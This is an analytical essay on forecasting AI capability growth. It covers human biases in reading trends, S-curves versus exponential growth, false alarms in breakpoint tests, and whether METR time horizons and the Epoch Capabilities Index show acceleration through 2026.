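Noise should barely have mattered for the straight lines. With 50 points, the slope can be estimated to within about 0.1 pixels per period, even from the noisier data, and the slopes in each set were 0.8 apart. A statistician who knew the set of slopes would give the observed slope a weight above 0.99 in both conditions. The participants gave it about 0.75 with low noise and about 0.5 with high noise, far less than the evidence justified.

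They may have judged the evidence by how messy it looked and neglected how much of it there was. This would fit the finding that people give too little weight to the number of cards, and perhaps the older result that students did worse when they saw more points from the same exponential curve. A single new value in a random series is the opposite case. It is vivid but of little use for predicting the future, and people overuse it. None of these experiments varied both the amount of data and the noise in both kinds of task, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

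### A hypothesis about people who follow AI

None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that people who follow AI will tend to underestimate a steep, established trend in its capabilities and to overreact to weak evidence that the trend's slope has changed.

The weighted average produces both errors if people apply a middling weight to everything. Suppose a measure of capability has a well-established trend of doubling every year. Yearly growth varies around this rate, and only a tenth of any deviation carries over into the next year. An observer assumes that typical growth is 20 percent and gives the latest growth figure a weight of 0.5.

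| Latest growth | Correct forecast of next year's growth | Observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 150% | 105% | 85% |
| 200% | 110% | 110% |
| 250% | 115% | 135% |

After an ordinary year the observer's forecast is 40 percentage points too low. If growth then jumps to 150 percent, the observer raises the forecast by 25 points when 5 would be right. The observer thinks progress has sped up a good deal, although most of the jump was noise, and the new forecast is still too low. It would be too high only if that year's growth exceeded 200 percent. After a slow year the observer overreacts in the other direction and may announce that progress has stalled.

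Now suppose growth has really risen to 150 percent and stayed there for years. The correct forecast is 150 percent, but the observer still forecasts 85. The observer therefore sees acceleration in a single good year but misses most of an acceleration shown by years of data.

The numbers are invented, and the forecast depends heavily on what growth rate the observer considers typical. Someone who compares AI with the wider economy might have 3 percent in mind. Someone who has studied charts of computing power for years may consider a yearly doubling normal and would hardly damp it at all, like Keren's Israelis with food prices. If the rate they consider typical is above the true one, they will forecast too high even in an ordinary year. The hypothesis applies more to newcomers than to people who work in the field.

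The second part also depends on how AI progress behaves. Massey and Wu's results imply that people will overreact if its growth rate seldom changes and the measurements are noisy. If the rate changes often and the measurements are precise, people will be too slow to notice when it does. People also tend to give too much weight to weak signals, such as one startling benchmark score, while a dozen modest results that all point the same way may deserve more attention than they get.

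If the hypothesis is right, forecasts of AI capabilities should mostly be too low while growth remains steep, but forecasters should tend to revise them too far after a single surprising result. Forecasts that were usually too high during steep, steady growth would count against the first prediction, unless the forecasters had learned to regard even faster growth as normal. It would count against the second if forecasts were too low and also moved too little after weak news.

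## What early data can and cannot show about the shape of growth

Several growth paths can fit a short, noisy data series equally well, so even a perfect statistician would sometimes misjudge fast growth. People also commonly mistake the steep part of an S-curve for growth at a rising percentage rate, but algebra rules out that reading.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, even while the gains per period are still growing. With $y$ for the quantity, $L$ for its ceiling and $k$ for its initial growth rate, this rate is also the slope of the curve on a logarithmic scale:

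$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{d\ln y}{dt}=k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right).$$

The growth rate and the gain per period move apart as the curve climbs:

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of its initial value | Gain per period, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |

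As a logistic curve rises from 1 to 50 percent of its ceiling, its absolute gain per period grows 25-fold while its percentage growth rate halves. The curve gets steeper on a linear chart until the inflection point, but it never gets steeper on a logarithmic chart. A single logistic curve therefore can't produce superexponential growth.

### Upward bends without feedback

If AI were speeding up its own development, its progress should bend upward on a logarithmic chart. The same bend can appear without any such feedback, because of noise, a new S-curve that starts on top of an old one, a measuring scale that stretches, faster growth in inputs, or the choice of which points to plot.

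In this example, an old method and a new one each follow an S-curve. The old method has a ceiling of 100 and reaches half of it in year 3. The new one has a ceiling of 10,000 and reaches half of it in year 10. Both almost triple every year at first.

| Year | Old method | New method | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 27 | 152% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 106% |
| 4 | 75 | 14 | 89 | 63% |
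| 5 | 90 | 41 | 131 | 48% |
| 6 | 96 | 122 | 218 | 67% |
| 7 | 99 | 357 | 456 | 109% |
| 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 141% |
| 9 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 136% |
| 10 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 96% |

Each method's growth rate falls every year, yet the total's growth rate nearly triples between years 5 and 8. This happens because the total's rate is an average of the two methods' rates, weighted by their size, and the weight shifts from a method that has almost stopped growing to one that is still growing fast. Someone whose chart began in year 5 would see growth of 67, 109 and 141 percent and might well expect 170 percent next, but growth would instead fall to 136 percent and then to 96 percent.

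Stacking of this kind may be common. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, notes that a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones. If new methods arrive at regular intervals and each raises the ceiling by the same factor, long-run growth is roughly exponential. The growth rate still rises for a while each time a new method takes over, so a steady sequence of inventions would also produce a few years of rising growth rates.

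Equal steps on a measuring scale can also differ in difficulty. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon, usually the time people need for software tasks that the system completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

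As an invented example, suppose that a year of steady improvement normally multiplies the time horizon by 10, but that going from 3 to 30 minutes takes only four months. A system that starts the year at 3 minutes has eight months left when it reaches 30, and ends the year at about 140 minutes, a 46-fold increase. The next year, growth drops back to tenfold, even though the pace of the underlying improvement never changed.

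This problem may not affect METR's published figures much. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and its time horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability almost perfectly once these are rescaled. The published trend may therefore track ability well, even if some of the horizons give the wrong number of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between difficulty and human time could flatten or steepen for tasks longer than those tested so far.

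The rule that an S-curve never accelerates in percentage terms applies only to the quantity that follows the curve. If that quantity is measured on a logarithmic scale, the underlying quantity can still accelerate in percentage terms. For example, a chess program's Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of its odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the rating followed an S-curve, those odds would grow faster than exponentially until the rating reached its inflection point.

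Faster growth in inputs such as computing power can speed up AI progress even if algorithms improve no faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score, on which steady yearly gains correspond to exponential growth in time horizons. By its central estimates, the score rises by 0.168 whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, and better algorithms add about 0.3 a year. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, ranging from about 0.1 to 0.5 a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, the score would gain about 0.53 a year. If companies began to expand compute tenfold a year, it would gain about 0.68, almost 30 percent more, with algorithms improving at the same rate. AI could also contribute to such a speed-up without doing any research, since sales of AI services help pay for chips.

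An estimated trend depends on where the data start as well as where they end. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 points a year in data from 2023 onward, but 0.42 when the data included earlier models. An analyst who compares the latest year with the longer-run trend will therefore find more acceleration than one who compares it with the trend since 2023.

Many charts show only models that set a record, which favours lucky measurements. If two equally good models compete for the record and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the higher score is on average 0.28 doublings too high. With ten such models, the highest score is on average 0.77 doublings too high. Going from two competitors to ten would thus raise the record by half a doubling even if the models were no better. If that happened within a year, a true pace of three doublings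 a year would look like 3.5.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write a general S-curve as

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=k\,H(y)\,y.$$

The damping term $H$ starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, $H=1-y/L$, where $L$ is the ceiling. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate $k$, but they show little about $H$ because it is still close to 1. They therefore show little about the ceiling, which depends entirely on $H$.

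Early logistic growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. At any point, a logistic curve is below the exponential it started on by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10 percent lower, or about 0.15 doublings. METR (2026) says the error bars on its time horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A 10 percent shortfall would be undetectable in one such measurement and hard to detect in a dozen, especially since a slightly slower exponential would fit almost as well.

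Better measurement would not always help. Suppose there is no damping until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so that $H$ is the smaller of 1 and $2-2y/L$. The first half of this curve is exactly exponential whatever the ceiling is, so we could not work out $L$ from it, however many exact measurements we had. Armstrong's *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives a practical reason to expect something like this. The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and if later buyers behave differently, early sales figures can't show how many later buyers there will be.

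Sandberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating an epidemic that spreads through two groups, one with 10 percent of the population and the other with 90 percent. They ran the simulation twice, with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. The case numbers were the same for the first 18 days and then diverged strongly, so any forecast based only on those early case numbers would have to be the same for both epidemics.

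In another simulation, they refitted a logistic curve to a growing outbreak as new data came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, around day 20, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each new forecast, so the outbreak always seemed about to slow down.

Sandberg and colleagues also drew five noisy points from the part of a logistic curve before its inflection point and used them to estimate the curve's ceiling, which was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the initial growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they assumed it was known. These averages make early estimates look better than they are. The method assumed at the start that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been 1, the correct value. The true values of the first three points were also smaller than the typical noise. Sandberg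 and colleagues note that a single trial is far more uncertain than the averages suggest.

Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a similar test without that assumption. He took 16 noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and planned to run the fit 1,000 times, but the software could not find a best-fitting curve. It failed again when the points extended up to the inflection point. With points from somewhat beyond the inflection point, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points from further along they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 points from the early part and still could not determine the ceiling.

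Early estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling tend towards twice the current level. A fit that puts the inflection point near today gives this result because a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues connect this tendency with the long record of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak. They also cite a July 2020 epidemic forecast that put total coronavirus infections at 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. They suggest treating early estimates of the ceiling as lower bounds, unless there is reason to think damping is strong from the start.

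Early data also cannot show that growth will continue without limit. A close exponential fit to past data is not evidence against a ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve would fit just as well. Superexponential fits are no more reliable, as the 1960 population forecast showed. For AI, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves that level off soon. However, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds that exponential, superexponential and levelling curves fit about equally well.

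Knowing that all growth must end doesn't show where it will level off either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* accepts that growth must end but says that people who use this to predict growth tend to be just as wrong as people who don't. A useful estimate of the ceiling has to come from knowledge of the process. In an epidemic, for example, the size of the population limits infections even when case numbers are still tiny.

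### A false alarm from ordinary noise

Suppose an AI capability doubles exactly three times a year, and six models come out at even intervals in each of two consecutive years. Each measurement misses the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. METR's error bars imply about this much error, since their 95 percent range extends a factor of two, or one doubling, each way, which is about two standard deviations.

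An analyst fits a straight line to each year's results on a logarithmic chart. With models at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 years, the squared distances from the middle of the year add up to 0.70, so each slope has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.70}}\approx0.60 \text{ doublings a year}.$$

The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is $\sqrt{0.60^2+0.60^2}\approx0.85$, so the difference will lie within about 1.66 of zero in 95 percent of cases.

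Measured slopes of 2.2 in the first year and 3.8 in the second differ by 1.6, which is just inside that range. The change would look dramatic, because the measured doubling time would have fallen from 5.5 months to 3.2. Less extreme false alarms are common. Under these assumptions, there is about an 8 percent chance that the second slope will be at least 1.5 times the first, and the same chance of the reverse. Roughly one comparison in six would therefore suggest a big acceleration or slowdown in a technology whose pace never changed.

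The true noise may be smaller than half a doubling because all systems attempt the same tasks, so some errors affect every score alike and cancel when METR compares models. It may also be larger, because real models lie above or below the trend for reasons unrelated to measurement. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths most relevant to the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

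The analyst in the example also knew how large the noise was. Someone who had to estimate the noise from the same twelve points would need a difference of about 1.95, rather than 1.66, to call the change significant.

### Searching for the bend

The example assumes that the analyst decided in advance to compare one calendar year with the next. But people often look at a chart, see where it seems to bend, and then test whether the slope changed there. The date at which a fitted trend may change its slope is called a breakpoint, and choosing the breakpoint that fits best makes false alarms more likely.

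A test at one fixed date gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With five unrelated tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^5$, or 23 percent, and with ten it is 40 percent. Trying ten dates on one series raises the rate by less than this, because tests at neighbouring dates use much of the same data. The rate is still well above 5 percent, because an analyst who searches several dates reports only the most striking result.

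In 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed searching for the most likely break date and testing for a change there, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018). Statisticians later worked out how strong the result must be to make up for the search. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) notes that the test statistic must be much larger than for a date fixed in advance. Letting the data also determine the number of breaks adds another search, and *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes tests that account for it.

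Casini and Perron warn that even these tests can have the wrong error rate when neighbouring errors are strongly correlated. That could easily happen with AI models, because successive releases from one company share methods and training data. A run of models that happen to suit the current benchmarks would look like a faster trend.

The search also works badly near the end of a series, where a couple of unusual points can produce almost any slope. The documentation for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, which performs such a search, cites a recommendation to exclude the first and last 15 percent of the data when there is no better guide. With three years of data, that excludes the latest five months, where people are most eager to find a break.

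Ho and colleagues measured how often a test for acceleration in AI capability scores gives a false alarm. They generated artificial histories in which progress never sped up, used a program to find the best breakpoint in each, and counted an acceleration if the slope after the breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. On average, the test gave a false alarm in 38 percent of these histories, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record.

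With a false-alarm rate like that, an alarm changes the odds only moderately. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that progress has sped up, and the program always detects it when it has. Out of 100 cases, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would increase the probability of a real acceleration from 20 to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag cases that deserve a closer look.

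### How long a real change takes to show

A test strict enough to avoid most false alarms can miss a real change. Suppose the pace suddenly rises from three doublings a year to six, with the same noise as before. An analyst knows when the change may have happened and compares the new slope with the previous year's, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The table gives the chance of detecting this change and the chance of detecting a smaller one, from three doublings a year to four.

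| Models released per year | Time since the change | Chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 6 | Chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 12 months | 94% | 22% |
| 60 | 3 months | 43% | 9% |
| 60 | 6 months | over 99% | 34% |

With six models a year, it takes between six months and a year to reliably detect a doubling of the pace. With ten times as many models, it takes perhaps half as long. Extra time helps more than extra models because it adds data points and also spreads them over a longer period, and a slope is hard to measure over a short period even with many points.

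If the analyst also had to search for the date, the test would need a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3, for instance, would lower the chance of detecting the doubling after a year from 94 percent to about 71 percent.

Detection was faster in Ho and colleagues' simulations, where the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up and the noise was moderate. The simulated histories contained many more than six models a year, with settings between 40 and 120. The quick detection also came with the high rate of false alarms, since a rule that reacts to a few months of fast progress will often react to luck. Noise affected detection speed most. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half its normal level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long.

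Smaller accelerations can go unnoticed for much longer. If growth rose from three doublings a year to four, an analyst with data on six models a year would miss the change almost four times out of five after one year. Two years of data on each side of the change would raise the chance of detecting it to 87 percent. By then, the capability would have grown 256-fold since the change, instead of the 64-fold expected from the old trend.

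## Whether measured AI capabilities have sped up

On most measures that go back far enough, AI capabilities have improved faster since about 2024 than before. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon and from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes.

### How the time horizon and the ECI work

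METR uses tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks this gave no usable figure, as Nguyen and Fithian report, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts each task six times. From the results METR estimates the chance $p$ that the system completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes:

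$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the system's ability and $\beta$ how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half, so $\log_2 t=\alpha/\beta$. A system with a two-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 has a 65 percent chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 35 percent chance on four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it has an 80 percent chance of success, is about 24 minutes.

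A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster. A system with that horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

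The ECI needs no human times. Its method, which Ho and colleagues developed, assumes that a system's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the system's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

The number $a$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A program adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores match the known scores as closely as possible. Two systems can be compared without taking the same tests, as long as other systems link those tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An arbitrary scale lets the index combine many benchmarks, but it makes a gain of ten points harder to interpret than a gain of two hours.

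### METR's successive doubling times

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and the November 2026 update put it at about 3.6 months. These estimates cover different periods and use different tasks, so the steady acceleration they seem to show may partly reflect those differences.

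| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The first five rows all use AI systems released by November 2025, so the differences between them don't come from newer systems. The 131-day figure is 65 days shorter than the seven-month figure. Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 accounts for 31 of those days, and changing the tasks accounts for the other 34.

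On the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 to 165 to 109 days as the starting date moves later, which is evidence that growth has sped up. Changing the tasks also shortens the doubling time, but that isn't evidence of acceleration. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks instead of 170, and more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower estimates at the start of the trend line and higher ones at the end make it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

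Other choices affect individual horizons much more than the trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. An error that makes every human time too short by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

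An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier set, and METR had to estimate how long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

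The update also has more open-ended tasks, on which AI systems did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. AI systems designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to work that a computer can check, and the pace on tasks that need judgment could be quite different.

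Growth in time horizons does not seem to have slowed during 2026. In January, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours. Reaching a 40-hour week from there within a year takes 2.9 doublings, or at most 4.1 months each. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, read version 1.1 as showing tenfold growth a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. That has not happened so far, as the latest doubling time still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

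The new doubling time doesn't clearly show faster growth than before. It is shorter than the 131 days measured since 2023 but longer than the 89 days measured since 2024.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

An analyst who compares doubling times can choose where each period starts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) avoids much of this problem by testing which kind of curve would have best predicted later results. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Progress at a steady pace appears as a straight line on all four.

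Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, $y$ is the measure and $t$ is time.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant, but different for reasoning models |
| Line with an optional break | One line or two joined lines | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises more and more slowly |
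| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Rises without limit as $t_0$ approaches |

Reasoning models are AI systems trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

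For the ECI, Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next result, refitted every curve and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the record. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. A very flexible curve gains little in this test from fitting known points closely, because it is judged on later points.

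Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One version, for instance, included only record-setting systems, and another included only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in the days between records with a sloping line, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, rather than a single straight-line trend, from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

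The result is stronger evidence than a breakpoint search would give, since such searches often found accelerations that weren't there in Ho and colleagues' simulations. But it still depends partly on hindsight. Epoch AI knew where to divide the data because everyone knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known.

The best-fitting curve also describes a pace that rose once and then stayed constant. If each advance in AI sped up the next, we would expect the pace to keep rising, as it does in the last five curves of the table. Several of those curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it gives little evidence about whether progress is still speeding up.

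WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. One possible reason is that it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another is that only about a year of its results predate reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up rely mostly on programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their systems heavily in both, because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. Other abilities may not have sped up as much.

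### The case for an S-curve

Two months before Epoch AI's study, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued that progress might already be slowing. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published.

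They chose the curve that minimized the squared errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of time. A 20 percent error is 36 minutes for a three-hour horizon and less than a minute for a four-minute one. Once squared, the first error counts about 2,000 times as much as the second. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems, whose horizons had risen in a fairly straight line over the previous year, as an S-curve does near its inflection point.

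The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR did not design its curve to minimize errors in minutes, and both comparisons used the data the curves were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own.

Later systems provide a better test. METR's horizons for systems released around June 2025 suggest a value of about 105 minutes at the inflection point, so the ceiling would be twice that, or about 3.5 hours.

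| System | Time horizon | Multiple of the 3.5-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 hours | at least 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | about a 40-hour week | about 11 |

METR had already published its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 when the paper came out, but that result alone could not rule out the S-curve because its error bars ran from under 2 hours to over 20. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve, because its entire range, 5.3 to 66 hours, was above the ceiling (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Part of the excess comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. But raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it only to 5.4 hours,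 less than half the central estimate for Opus 4.6.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a basic language model can do:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is the ability of the basic model and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for systems without reasoning training. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much $b$ and $r$ contribute. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves. In the fitted version, basic ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then levels off.

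This forecast did better than the simple S-curve but was still too low. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached about 6 hours in early July 2026, but Mythos Preview had already passed 16 hours that spring. The original seven-month trend, which many people had considered alarmingly fast, was also too slow.

The paper includes a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together, one for each new technology. Their product first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each technology matures, and finally levels off. It cannot speed up in percentage terms, because its percentage growth rate is the sum of the separate rates, each of which only falls. A *sum* of S-curves can speed up, as happens when a new method overtakes an old one. The fitted model can also speed up, because the 1 in its formula means that reasoning adds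 to existing ability before it starts to dominate.

These forecasts failed, but it could still be true that growth will end unless new breakthroughs keep coming. That claim is hard to test because anyone can credit continued growth to another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

### Do equal steps on the chart mean equal progress?

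Even an undisputed bend in a chart shows acceleration only on that chart's scale. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2. In METR's current figures, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025. That is about four doublings, three of them within the range where difficulty barely rises. Models crossed that range in a period that overlaps with the first months of reasoning models, so this progress could easily look like part of the acceleration associated with them.

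Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch by inferring how hard each task was from which AI systems had solved it. They tested the result on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. On all 12 measures, it predicted success better than an assumption of evenly rising difficulty. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The flat stretch doesn't explain away the measured acceleration, because METR's published horizons still closely follow the systems' overall ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

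The more general problem is that capability has no natural unit, as chess ratings also illustrate. We could count hours, doublings or the share of a company's projects that a system can complete. All these scales rank the systems in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which one measures capability itself.

The ECI has the same problem. With a slope of 1, a system one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent, and a system two units above it scores 88 percent. The first and second units count equally on the index, but the second could take far more research or make far less difference to users.

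Human time is a familiar unit, but it may also mean something different for long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one small error, while most projects that take months can be split into parts. If a six-month project is mostly made up of week-long tasks, a system that can handle a week of work might soon manage six months by coordinating copies of itself. Its time horizon would then rise sharply with only a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a large project well is itself hard.

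The answer also depends on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but in another test it rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, which Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. The instructions for this kind of job are unusually precise because the original program shows exactly what the new one should do.

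The 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could partly reflect a shared flaw. Both depend on benchmarks, and people who design benchmarks tend to choose problems that current systems find difficult but not hopeless. Companies then train their systems on similar problems. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence that capabilities sped up than it might seem.

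If reasoning models beat other models released at the same time, that part of Epoch AI's result holds on any scale that keeps the systems in the same order. The claim that they then improved two to three times as fast may depend on the scale, because reasoning models reached levels that other models had not, and steps may be easier there. If steps became steadily easier at higher levels, the whole trend would bend gradually, but that alone would not make one kind of model jump ahead of another.

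### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, a single new data point, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, seemed to be well above the earlier trend. Some observers saw this as acceleration. Others thought Anthropic was catching up after a slower period or had done a much larger training run.

How surprising the result was depends on which trend we extend from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in late November. A doubling time of 196 days, close to the well-known seven-month trend, gives about 9 hours in early April. A doubling time of 131 days gives 11 hours, and one of 89 days, the pace since 2024, gives 15. METR's figure of at least 16 hours is almost twice the first forecast but barely above the last.

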